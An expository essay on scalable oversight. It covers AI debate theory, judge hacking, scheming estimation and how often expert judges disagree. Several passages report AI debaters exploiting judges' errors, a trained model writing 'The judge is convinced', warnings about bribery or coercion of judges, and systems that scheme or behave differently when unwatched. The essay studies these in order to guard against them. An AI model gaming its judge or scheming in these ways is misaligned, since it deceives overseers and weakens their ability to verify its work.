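Alice can win the debate if she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge sides with her. A polynomial-time judge can settle problems in P without any statements, and problems in NP with one statement from one system. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in Go is an example, if the rules limit the number of turns. A novice can't judge a champion's opening move, but can watch two champions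 play the game out and count the score.

This is a lot of power to get from a weak judge, but the theorem assumes that the judge, *H*, is an algorithm that applies the same rule correctly every time. It also allows its user to choose a different *H* for each problem, and nobody can choose a human judge's rule in this way. Both debaters are assumed to have unlimited computing power and to play perfectly. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as analogies and leave experiments to test whether people make good enough judges.

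The debaters must also be able to show the judge whatever the last step depends on. The paper points out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the coin stays hidden. Two AI systems could usefully debate whether the patient with the torn meniscus should have surgery if the answer depended on something like whether she had already tried physiotherapy, because her medical notes would show that. If it depended on whether the tear was causing her pain, both systems might argue very well, but neither could show the judge whether it was.

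### Human judgments as the definition of a right answer

In the prime-counting debate, an honest Alice has to know how many primes there are, which could take an astronomical amount of work. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed this problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). "Doubly efficient" means that the judge has little to do and an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation.

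Their model starts with a long set of instructions, *M*, for answering a question *x*. Most of the steps are mechanical, but now and then the instructions call for a human judgment. The theory represents people as an oracle, *O*, which returns an answer *O(u)* to any question *u* in a single step. The right answer to *x* is then, by definition, the output of the instructions when the oracle supplies the human judgments:

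$$\text{right answer to } x = M^{O}(x)$$

Alice follows the instructions and writes down the result of every step. Bob can cross-examine her by pointing to a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. When an instruction involves chance, Alice states the probability of each next step, and the judge consults the oracle only if Bob disputes one of those probabilities (*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, 2026). *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) uses the same model of human judgment and also aims to use the oracle as little as possible.

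As Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) note in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, these analyses treat human judgments as defining what is correct. That is reasonable for some evaluative claims. If the question *u* is whether the patient would accept a small risk of infection for a fair chance of less pain, her considered answer is at least close to being the standard. But the approach suits explanations poorly. If the oracle had shared surgeons' old confidence in trimming a torn meniscus, a recommendation to operate would have been correct by definition.

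Where the last step really is reliable, the theory implies that oversight can be extremely cheap. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how many bits of a debate the judge has to read, counting the question as well as the statements, and called the smallest sufficient number the debate query complexity. Their construction treats a computation as a circuit of simple gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. For a circuit with *s* gates, reading the name takes log₂ *s* bits. The judge then reads the gate's two inputs and its output, so the total is at most

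$$\log_2 s + 3$$

The paper proves that efficient debate can decide exactly the problems that a judge can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the input. For a circuit with a million gates, the judge needs to read about 23 bits. The judge can't do much better, because any question whose answer depends on every bit of the input requires reading at least log₂ *n* bits, or about 20 for an input of a million bits. Allowing the judge to choose at random what to read makes little difference.

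On these assumptions, a harder problem barely increases the human work, which is about the best result one could hope for if oversight gets harder only in degree. But the debaters in the proof again have unlimited computing power. The paper leaves open what happens when they don't, and how many more queries would be needed if some steps required human value judgments. Because the verdict depends entirely on the few things the judge reads, a judge who misjudges the disputed step gets the wrong answer, whereas someone who reviews a whole report may misjudge one paragraph and still reach the right conclusion.

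### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Cross-examination requires Alice to write out the whole argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) explain in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that, for an AI system that writes software, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. In a recursive debate like the one about primes, the debaters expand only the part they disagree about. This is much less work, but it lets a dishonest debater use a trick.

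The trick is to break an easy question into parts that are too hard for anyone to answer. Suppose Alice falsely claims that a 600-digit number is prime. A quick test can show that such a number is not prime without revealing what divides it, so Bob knows she is wrong. Alice argues that the number has no divisor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. One of these statements is false, but Bob can't tell which without finding the divisor, and that could take longer than the age of the universe. If the rules make him choose a statement to attack, he can only guess. Each further split forces him to guess again, and he will almost certainly lose.

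Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments had emerged in practice when people tried out recursive debate. They also seem likely in ordinary advice. A long argument for a medical treatment or an investment may contain dozens of plausible steps, and an expert can be fairly sure that the conclusion is wrong without knowing which step is flawed.

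In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, only gives the probability that each is true. Alice then has to pick one of his probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. In the example, Bob can say 50% for each half of the range. Those figures are too low to support her claim that both statements are true, and she can't show that either figure is wrong, because she doesn't know where the divisor is either. An obfuscated argument now fails because neither side can find the flaw.

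The paper proves that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using computing effort comparable to the prover's. For an honest prover to win, her argument must be stable, which means roughly that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't change the conclusion. (The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version corrects this.) For example, if an argument needs 100 independent steps to hold, its conclusion has a 90% chance of being true when each step has a 99.9% chance, but only a 37% chance when each step has a 99% chance. The conclusion then depends on telling 99% from 99.9%, which no human judge can do reliably.

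Brown-Cohen and colleagues think people should distrust any argument that depends on combining many imprecise judgments very precisely. Such an argument loses the debate even when it is sound, which they regard as erring on the side of safety. This caution seems right, but it may exclude a lot of good advice. A doctor's diagnosis often rests on many weak signs, and it isn't known how often the case for one could be put in a stable form.

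### When the judge is wrong

All of these results require a judge who is right at the last step, or at least right often enough. The usual remedy for judges' errors is to add more judges. The earlier formula for averaging the scores of *n* judges with a shared bias *b* assumed that the rest of their errors were independent. Here, each judge's individual error has variance *s*², and the individual errors of any two judges have correlation *r*.

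The error of the average score is *b* plus the average of the individual errors. Since the individual errors have a mean of zero, the expected square of this sum is *b*² plus the variance of their average. That variance is made up of *n* individual variances, each equal to *s*², and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances between different judges, each equal to *rs*², all divided by *n*²:

$$\frac{ns^2 + n(n-1)rs^2}{n^2} = s^2\left[r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right]$$

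The expected squared error is therefore

$$b^2 + s^2\left[r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right]$$

Suppose the judges have no shared bias, *s* is 10 points and *r* is 0.4. The expected squared error is 100 for one judge and 42.4 for 25 judges, and it never falls below 40, however many judges are added. Any number of these judges is therefore equivalent to at most two and a half independent ones. The correlation can be much higher when the judges are AI systems. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated it at 0.94 to 0.97 on one benchmark for juries of copies of a single model.

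Correlated errors, unlike a shared bias, can make all the judges too generous about one answer and too harsh about the next. Over many answers these mistakes cancel out. But someone who wants advice about one decision can't remove the judges' shared mistake about it by consulting more judges of the same kind.

An adversary makes things worse, because the formula describes judges who score whatever they are given, while in a debate the debaters choose which question the judge has to settle. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) already warned that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge, or might even try bribery or coercion. Judge hacking is now the name for winning a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of being right. It can be crude. In one training run in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model arguing without an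 opponent began writing remarks such as "The judge is convinced". Judges may find subtler versions hard to resist even when they think carefully, since none of the reasoning styles human judges used in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) protected them from the biases it studied.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) argues that random human errors should average out over training, so theorists worry less about them than about systematic errors, which the safety case needs to limit. A post from the UK's AI Security Institute, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, tries to supply that limit by assuming that people are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, ε, though nobody knows which ones. Its protocol lets Bob, who argues against Alice's claim, overrule the human answers on any set of questions he chooses, up to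 that fraction. If both players have unlimited computing power, Alice can then win only with an argument that holds up under the most damaging errors within that limit.

It is hard to decide what ε is a fraction of. Suppose a judge is wrong on 1% of the questions that people normally ask. Trained debaters may steer towards strange questions that almost nobody asks, and most of these could be among the 1% that the judge gets wrong. The judge would then be wrong in most debates despite an excellent record in ordinary use. The post acknowledges this problem but doesn't fully solve it.

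A reader of the post raised the more basic objection that nobody can measure ε on questions that have no known answers to compare with the human ones. The reply was that spending more on larger teams with more expertise and time sometimes yields better answers, which researchers could use to estimate how often ordinary judges are wrong. Failing that, a developer could raise ε until the method stopped producing useful work and then lower it a little. The first suggestion works if the judges' errors shrink with effort, in which case oversight gets harder only in degree. The second sets ε by what is practical and gives no assurance that it is high enough.

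Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata wrote a 2026 paper on judge hacking, subtitled "A call for solutions". According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the three researchers show that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries might reduce the danger. Enlarging a jury would not help if its members shared a bias.

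When jurors share a tendency to err, majority voting can make a wrong verdict more likely. If each of 25 independent jurors has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 85% of the time. On a misleading question, where each juror's chance is only 40%, that falls to about 15%. A larger jury would therefore help a debater who can find such questions. For this reason, Voudouris, Witte and Akata stress the worst case over all the claims an adversary could bring before the jury, rather than the average case.

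The paper leaves several design questions open, including whether to give more weight to more confident jurors, whether jurors should talk before they vote, and whether to mix people with AI systems. Experiments have begun to address these questions. For example, Carro and colleagues report that adding more copies of one model to a panel did not correct an error that most of the copies shared.

### Ten papers with one assumption

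Pieces of evidence can share a mistake, just as jurors can, and Bowkis and colleagues make this central to their argument about using AI agents to do safety research. Developers hope one generation of agents could study the next and help estimate the chance that it is scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, but argue that people could still become confident in a dangerous system, because the estimate involves hard-to-supervise tasks that scalable oversight methods don't yet handle.

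Breaking the work into parts has limited benefit because some parts still require judgment. To estimate whether a new system is scheming, someone has to decide how relevant an experiment is, perhaps one run on a smaller model deliberately trained to misbehave. Experts may disagree about this, but existing protocols generally assume that a single person can answer each part clearly and correctly. If that assumption fails for an important part, the error carries into the overall estimate.

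Even if people judge every part correctly, they still have to combine the results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers, each giving some evidence that the next system is not scheming. If the papers are independent, together they are strong evidence. But they might all rely on one theory of how AI agents behave, and if that theory is wrong, the evidence from all ten fails.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that the system is scheming at 50%, and each paper's result is twice as likely if it isn't. Ten independent results would multiply the odds against scheming by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, leaving a chance of about 0.1%. Now suppose that even after reading the papers there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is false and the results show nothing. If the theory is false, the chance of scheming is still 50%, so the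 overall chance is about 10%, a hundred times higher, even though no individual paper contains a mistake.

Similarly, an AI system might recommend meniscus surgery and cite ten studies that all lacked a sham-surgery group. A reader who checked each citation against its source would find nothing wrong.

According to Bowkis and colleagues, three things could make AI agents' research findings more correlated than they look. The agents may have the same weights and training data, the people who review their work share biases, and whole fields share methods and concepts. Some of these links are easy to spot, but others can involve a whole group of papers without showing up between any two of them. Asking an agent to pick out the few most important papers would make the links easier to follow, but people would then have to trust the agent's choice. In many fields later work exposes such mistakes,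 but here the first sign could be the release of a dangerous system.

Prover-estimator debate partly deals with uncertain evidence because it uses probabilities. However, one of its ways of making an argument stable is to take a majority vote over several pieces of evidence for the same claim, which requires the pieces to be independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a post by a 14-year-old student of the subject, quotes the 2025 paper's statement that this independence "cannot be verified via calls to the oracles". The post describes a blind spot that occasionally makes every piece of evidence fail at once. Each piece has the same error rate as it would if the pieces were independent, so testing them one at a time doesn't reveal the blind spot. With a correlation *r* of just 0.01, any amount of evidence is worth at most 100 independent pieces, because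 the formula for judges gives a limit of 1/*r*.

One reply is that an imperfect method can still be useful. Bowkis and colleagues accept that breaking up a task helps as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, and they say that how often this is true of safety research is an open question. It is plainly true of some advice. For example, a surgeon can judge more reliably whether a knee catches than whether an operation will help. But the judgments about the parts still have to be combined, and a judge who has become more accurate about each of the ten papers could still be overconfident about the ten taken together.

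Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, made a related argument to Jan Leike, who is more optimistic about automating this research. Pfau said that science can be trusted largely because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, and that this would stop working if copies of one model did most of the research. He added that judgment calls occur throughout the work. A model that writes code for an experiment also decides what to plot and which patterns are worth mentioning, so nobody can separate out the judgment calls and check them.

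Leike agreed that correlated errors were a concern. He expected a period in which people still evaluated the important results, which would give them a chance to notice the errors and instruct the models to avoid them. He thought most of the small judgment calls arguably don't matter very much. He also conceded that getting models to perform better on fuzzy tasks was one of the plan's biggest weak points. Pfau worried that human data would become a worse guide as models improved. Leike replied that a system at roughly human level could learn from data collected from human researchers. Pfau answered that models that read huge amounts of research could develop good instincts that nobody else could follow, and people would have to trust those instincts or accept much slower progress.

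Leike's first reply is convincing for errors that someone would notice by looking closely at a result. It is less convincing for errors that look right to reviewers, which are the kind Bowkis and colleagues expect to remain after training on human approval. Leike may be right that most small judgment calls don't matter, but someone still has to work out which ones do.

People can also trust a result because of how it was produced. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. Someone can check a long multiplication by working through it, or rely on a calculator because calculators are known to be reliable. With an AI adviser, evidence about the process could include its record on similar questions, how its developers trained it, and whether it behaves differently when it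 seems to think nobody is watching. Most trust in experts combines both kinds of evaluation.

When an output is too hard to judge, people can judge the process that produced it instead, but they need a way to tell which processes are good. People learned to trust calculators on sums they could check. Bowkis and colleagues describe the corresponding difficulty for AI systems. A developer can train a model on easy tasks and hope that the skill carries over to hard ones, but can't directly measure whether it has without some way of evaluating the hard ones. A better theory of how skills carry over would help, and so would better oversight of the hard tasks, but how to oversee those tasks is the original problem.

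### Questioning a model as an interactive proof

Most people who take advice from AI have one system they can question, with no second system arguing the other side and no jury. Zhang and colleagues propose treating such a conversation as an interactive proof, a procedure in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weak verifier who doesn't trust it. The user is the verifier and, unlike the judge in the debate theorems, may make mistakes.

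The claim under review stays fixed while the user asks for details and checks them. Each passed check adds to the evidence, and the user accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a level chosen in advance. The user rejects the claim if any check fails or the rounds run out. A check counts only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however cleverly the system answers. Asking a chatbot whether it is sure, or asking it to explain itself more clearly, would not count.

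In the paper's example, an organiser wants to know whether a conference schedule has any conflicts. If there are *J* requirements and the organiser checks one at random against the records, the chance of catching a schedule with a conflict is at least 1/*J*. This is weak when *J* is large. With 100 requirements and one conflict, the organiser would have to check nearly all of them to be confident of finding it. Random checks work much better when an error shows up in many places. For example, the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a test of whether two tables of numbers multiply to give a third. It multiplies both sides of the equation by a random column of zeros and ones. If the third table is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time.

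If the user makes no mistakes, a false claim passes five such tests at most 1 time in 32. But every extra test also gives a true claim another chance to fail. Suppose the user carries out each test correctly 98% of the time and any mistake leads to rejection. A true claim then passes five tests about 90% of the time, but passes 20 only about 67% of the time. The paper gives conditions under which a series of small checks can keep both false acceptances and false rejections acceptably low when one big check requiring the same total effort cannot. These conditions depend on how much easier each small check is, how much the user knows, and how quickly the user tires.

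The results show that people can sometimes verify an argument they could never have produced, even if they are fallible and can't see inside the system. But somebody has to supply the checks and show how often they catch a false claim. This is easy for a claim about the infection rate after knee surgery, but nobody has a test of a knee with a known chance of catching the error if "the tear is causing your pain" is false. Zhang and colleagues also limit their model to statements with a definite truth value that someone could in principle determine, which may exclude "the operation is worth it for you".

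## Studies of disagreement among experts

The formal theories rely on a judge who is always or usually right about the last step of an argument. Researchers can measure how often judges are right if there is a reference answer, meaning an answer that people accept as correct and score others against. Most explanations and evaluations don't have one, but researchers can still give the same case to several qualified people and count how often they agree. If judgment claims are harder to check than facts, experts should presumably agree less about explanations than about facts, and least about evaluations.

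### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Experts can agree by luck, so raw agreement rates often look better than they should. Suppose two reviewers each accept 25% of the papers sent to a conference and give the same verdict on 75% of them. If both had chosen papers at random, they would both accept 6.25% (0.25 × 0.25) and both reject 56.25% (0.75 × 0.75), and so would agree on 62.5% by chance alone. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a measure, now called Cohen's kappa, that corrects for this:

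$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.75 - 0.625}{1 - 0.625} \approx 0.33$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so these reviewers' agreement is a third of the way from chance to perfect. Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is, which makes comparisons between studies rough.

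### Judging papers, premiums and prison sentences

The example is very close to what happened at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In 2014 its programme chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. They revisit the experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Of the 166 papers that completed it, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 26%, which gives a kappa of 0.33. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

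Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, describe a 2021 repeat of the experiment with 882 papers. The committees didn't know that anyone else was reviewing the same papers. They disagreed on 203 of them (23.0%), compared with the 35.1% that random decisions would have produced, so kappa was about 0.35. This slightly overstates how much the committees agreed, because it counts as agreements 118 papers that were withdrawn. Without those, kappa was about 0.31. Submissions had increased more than fivefold since 2014, but the reviewing was about as consistent as before.

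Reviewers in 2021 could also flag papers for an ethics review. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. The two sets still agreed on 96% of papers because neither flagged most of them, but kappa was only about 0.11. A high rate of agreement could similarly mislead anyone who has people check an AI system's answers for rare harms.

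The committees had particular trouble agreeing on the best papers. When one committee chose a paper for a talk or a "spotlight", the other made the same choice only 11% of the time. Cortes and Lawrence found something similar when they checked citations of the 2014 papers. Reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with later citations among accepted papers, but rejected papers with higher scores tended to gain more citations. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a flawed measure of quality, and accepted papers have a narrow range of scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect. But if AI advice is similar, experts could teach a system to avoid bad answers and still give it little reliable guidance on which of two decent answers is better.

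To find out where the disagreement came from, Cortes and Lawrence split the score that reviewer *j* gave paper *i* into three parts:

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

The term *f* is the part of the score that all reviewers of the paper share, *b* is how generous the reviewer is in general, and ε is that reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. Their variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Differences in generosity therefore accounted for less than a tenth of the variation, and reviewers' particular opinions of papers accounted for about half of the rest. Cortes and Lawrence call this portion subjective, but ε combines considered differences in taste with careless reading, and the model can't separate their effects.

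A survey of the senior reviewers in 2021 suggests that both occurred. It covered 99 of the 203 papers on which the committees had split. In 48% of responses, the reviewer said the paper had been borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45% the reviewer stood by the original decision, and in 7% thought the other committee had been right. Some committees had missed an incorrect proof or closely related earlier work that the other committee noticed. More careful reading would fix those mistakes, but it might not settle a dispute about how much a result matters.

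Well-paid professionals also disagree, not just peer reviewers, who are unpaid and often rushed. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation in judgments that ought to be the same. They recommend noise audits, in which an organisation gives the same cases to many of its professionals. Kahneman described one at an insurance company in an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019). Some fifty underwriters read realistic cases and set a premium for each. The audit measured disagreement as the difference between two randomly chosen underwriters' premiums, divided by the average of the two. For example, premiums of $8,000 and $14,000 differ by about 55%.

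That was also the median difference the audit found, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. For claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, it was 43%. When 828 senior executives were asked how much variation they would expect in expert judgments, their median answer was 10%.

Judges disagree with one another about as much as underwriters do. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* describes a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years, or half the average. The amount of disagreement does not show that the two jobs involve different kinds of judgment. A premium is largely a forecast of losses, and an insurer can eventually compare many premiums with the claims it paid. A prison sentence also expresses a view about how much punishment a crime deserves, which no later event will test.

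### Many teams with the same data

For explanations, the closest evidence comes from many-analysts studies, in which separate teams of researchers test the same hypothesis on the same data. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams the records of 2,053 footballers and 3,147 referees, and asked whether players with darker skin were more likely to get red cards. The median estimate was an odds ratio of 1.31, meaning that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest-skinned. The teams' estimates ranged from 0.89, a slight effect in the other direction, to 2.93. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect.

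The range exaggerates the disagreement. The highest estimate was so imprecise that its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.11 to 78.66, and only one other team's estimate was above 1.71. Still, someone who hired one of these teams at random would have had about a three in ten chance of being told that there was no significant effect. The teams made different but defensible choices, such as whether to adjust for a player's position or height, and used 21 different combinations of adjustments. Results varied about as much among teams with more statistical expertise as among the others, and the analyses that other teams rated highly were no more consistent.

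The teams were estimating a correlation, and these data could not show what caused it. Although their estimates differed, 78% of the analysts agreed, after discussing one another's results, that the effect was positive and the mechanism unknown. They rated their agreement that referee bias was the likely cause at an average of only 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 7.

For *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues sent 70 teams the brain scans of 108 people who had made decisions about risky gambles. Each team answered yes or no to nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions. No two teams analysed the data in the same way, and on each hypothesis an average of 20% of teams disagreed with the majority. Two randomly chosen teams would therefore disagree about 29% of the time, compared with 40% by chance, which gives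 a kappa of roughly 0.27.

The researchers then pooled the statistical maps behind the teams' answers. The maps were much more consistent than the answers, and together they supported four of the nine hypotheses, including three that most teams had rejected. If the pooled analysis is right, a majority vote would have been wrong on those three, even though the teams collectively had the evidence to get them right. Overseers who collect only verdicts on AI outputs may similarly discard useful information.

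The most mixed results come from social science. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), 73 teams used survey data from 31 countries to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. Just over half of their 1,253 statistical models showed no significant effect, about a quarter showed a negative one and 17% a positive one. The teams reached 89 conclusions, because some gave separate ones for two measures of immigration. They rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23 and said in 12 that the data couldn't test it.

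Breznau and colleagues catalogued 107 common decisions in the analyses, along with the researchers' expertise and prior beliefs, but these explained less than 5% of the variation in the numerical results. The share of a team's own tests that supported its conclusion explained only about a third of the variation in teams' conclusions, so teams with similar results interpreted them differently.

Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses rather than one. They had more than one measure of immigration and six measures of policy support, in areas as different as jobs, health care and housing, and an effect could exist for only some of these. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they had wanted to reproduce the common situation in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable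 for testing it. Both points seem right. Some of the disagreement was about what the question meant, but people who ask an AI system whether immigration undermines the welfare state leave the same things unspecified.

Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, argue that three avoidable pitfalls contributed to the variation, so better practice might reduce it. Expertise explained little of the variation in the football and immigration studies, but *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, a more recent study of another kind of brain imaging, found that it did make a difference.

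### Questions that should have one answer

Researchers who build tests for AI systems have found that experts often disagree even on factual questions, which suggests that judgment is not the only source of their disagreement. GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues published in 2023, has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions, and other specialists in the same field, who had or were pursuing doctorates, answered 65% of them correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, despite having unrestricted web access and spending more than half an hour on each question on average. Random guessing would have produced a score of about 25%.

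After answering, the specialists saw the official answer and the reasoning behind it. Excluding the clear mistakes they then recognised raises their score to 74%, so a second look and a good explanation could correct roughly a quarter of their errors. The rest could be mistakes by the specialists, mistakes in the answer key, or badly worded questions. Developers often use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that generally includes only those both specialist validators got right. Experts agree about the answers in this subset largely because of how its creators selected it.

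Answer keys can also be wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 test of 2,500 very hard questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, was supposed to have clear and verifiable answers. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research directly contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of it, which lasted less than a thousandth of a second, and chemists predict it would not be a gas. The exam's creators then commissioned their own review of this part of the test and put the rate of expert disagreement at about 18%. FutureHouse blamed the original checking process, in which reviewers did not have to verify an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes.

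Similar problems turn up in more ordinary tests. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) looked at cybersecurity questions on which at least half of the AI models tested had chosen the same answer and been marked wrong. An AI checker with access to authoritative sources disputed the official answer to 23.8% of the 998 questions it examined. These questions were chosen because they looked suspicious, so the error rate across the whole tests is probably much lower. *DeepFact* (2026) compared its fact-checking system with the human labels on 200 claims from an existing benchmark. The system and the labels differed on 36 claims. After inspecting these, the researchers thought that 32 of the differences probably reflected noise in the labels, such as ambiguous claims.

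Most of these disputes seem to be problems of degree. A chemist who spends an afternoon on the oganesson question can show that the official answer is wrong, and other chemists can check her reasons.

### Grading advice and professional work

HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, comes closer to everyday AI advice. For 5,000 conversations about health, 262 physicians wrote criteria that a good response should meet. OpenAI also created a smaller set of 34 criteria that several physicians had agreed were important, such as whether a response tells someone with an emergency to get help. Even with these agreed criteria, pairs of physicians agreed on whether a response met them only about 55% to 75% of the time, depending on the category. Two people who answer yes equally often will agree on at least half of yes-or-no questions by chance, so kappa can't have been much above 0.1 at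 the lower end or 0.5 at the upper end.

GDPval, which OpenAI also published in 2025, tests AI systems on work from 44 occupations, such as legal briefs, engineering designs and nursing care plans. Professionals in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. The graders agreed 71% of the time, which is a kappa of about 0.4 if chance agreement is 50%. This level of agreement is similar to the peer-review results, even though graders could examine the finished documents and typically spent about an hour on each comparison.

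Neither figure measures how much of the disagreement more effort could remove. Two nurses might prefer different care plans because one missed a dosing error in the plan she chose, or because one gives more weight to the patient's independence. Either case counts as one disagreement.

### Whether disagreement rises from facts to values

*Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence against a simple rise in disagreement from objective to subjective claims. The study divided 800 claims from peer reviews of machine-learning papers into 444 objective claims, such as that a paper lacks a certain comparison, and 356 subjective ones, about matters such as novelty or significance. Two annotators labelled each claim as supported, partly supported, not supported or impossible to determine. A human had to break the tie for 41.4% of the objective claims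 and 38.2% of the subjective ones.

However, the two annotators were language models. For these figures, they read only the discussion between a paper's authors and its reviewers and judged whether it supported the claim, rather than deciding for themselves whether the paper was novel. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues suggest that objective claims caused more trouble because the relevant fact can be buried in a long manuscript, but this can't explain the result, because the models never saw the manuscripts. They also suggest that vague claims led both models to choose the noncommittal labels, which is more plausible. The gap of 3.2 percentage points is also small enough to be due to chance.

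Two people with training in computer science labelled 300 of the 800 claims and agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of about 0.96. So people can agree very well about whether a discussion supports even a subjective claim. But high agreement under one standard does not show that the standard is right. When the models relabelled all 800 claims using only the papers, with a human again settling disagreements, the final labels matched those from the discussions just 22% of the time.

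The following table compares studies that measured agreement between people. Several of the kappas are calculated from the published rates of agreement.

| What the experts judged | Source | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a discussion supports a reviewer's claim | Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues | not given | 0.96 |
| Whether two papers are in a genuine dispute over who was first | *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) | 81% | 0.62 |
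| What type of dispute it is | *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* | 52% | 0.40 |
| Whether claims in weather reports hold up | *Zephyrus-R1* (2026) | 46–57% | 0.21–0.31 |
| Whether brain scans support a hypothesis | Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues | 71% | 0.27 |
| Whether to accept a paper | Cortes and Lawrence; Beygelzimer and colleagues | 74%; 77% | 0.33; 0.35 |
| Which of two pieces of professional work is better | GDPval | 71% | about 0.4 |
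| Whether health advice meets a criterion | HealthBench | 55–75% | at most about 0.1–0.5 |

Agreement in these studies does not fall steadily as the task moves from facts to values. The meteorologists in *Zephyrus-R1* only had to label 100 claims from weather reports as supported, refuted or neutral, yet they agreed no better than reviewers choosing papers for a conference. In contrast, *AStockArena* (2026) reports a mean kappa of 0.81 between two people with finance backgrounds who audited the decisions of AI trading systems, though both also co-wrote the paper and worked from shared criteria. Clear criteria seem to matter at least as much as the type of claim.

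Comparisons within a single study are more informative because they keep the people and the material the same. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, two annotators labeled 100 pairs of papers. They agreed fairly well about whether there was a genuine dispute over priority, but less well about which earlier work it concerned and what type of dispute it was. The researchers discarded the type labels because agreement on them was so low. This fits the idea that interpretation makes agreement harder, but it is one small study.

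### What disagreement can and cannot reveal

Suppose a set of yes-or-no questions has right answers, and two experts disagree on a share *d* of them. One of the two must be wrong each time they disagree, so if their error rates are *e*₁ and *e*₂,

$$\frac{e_1 + e_2}{2} \geq \frac{d}{2}$$

The GDPval graders disagreed on 29% of comparisons. If one piece of work in each comparison was truly better, the average grader was wrong at least 14.5% of the time. In a larger group, the share of people who are right can't exceed the share who gave the most common answer. For the immigration hypothesis that share was 54 out of 89, so if there was a single right conclusion, at most 61% of the teams' conclusions were right.

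Agreement offers no corresponding guarantee, because experts who always agree could always be wrong. In the earlier formula for averaging judges, subtracting one judge's score from another's cancels the shared bias *b*, so comparing the judges can't reveal it. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both choose papers by counting their references. Their decisions would be consistent but not correct. Surgeons who agreed that trimming a torn meniscus relieved pain were in a similar position until the sham-surgery trial.

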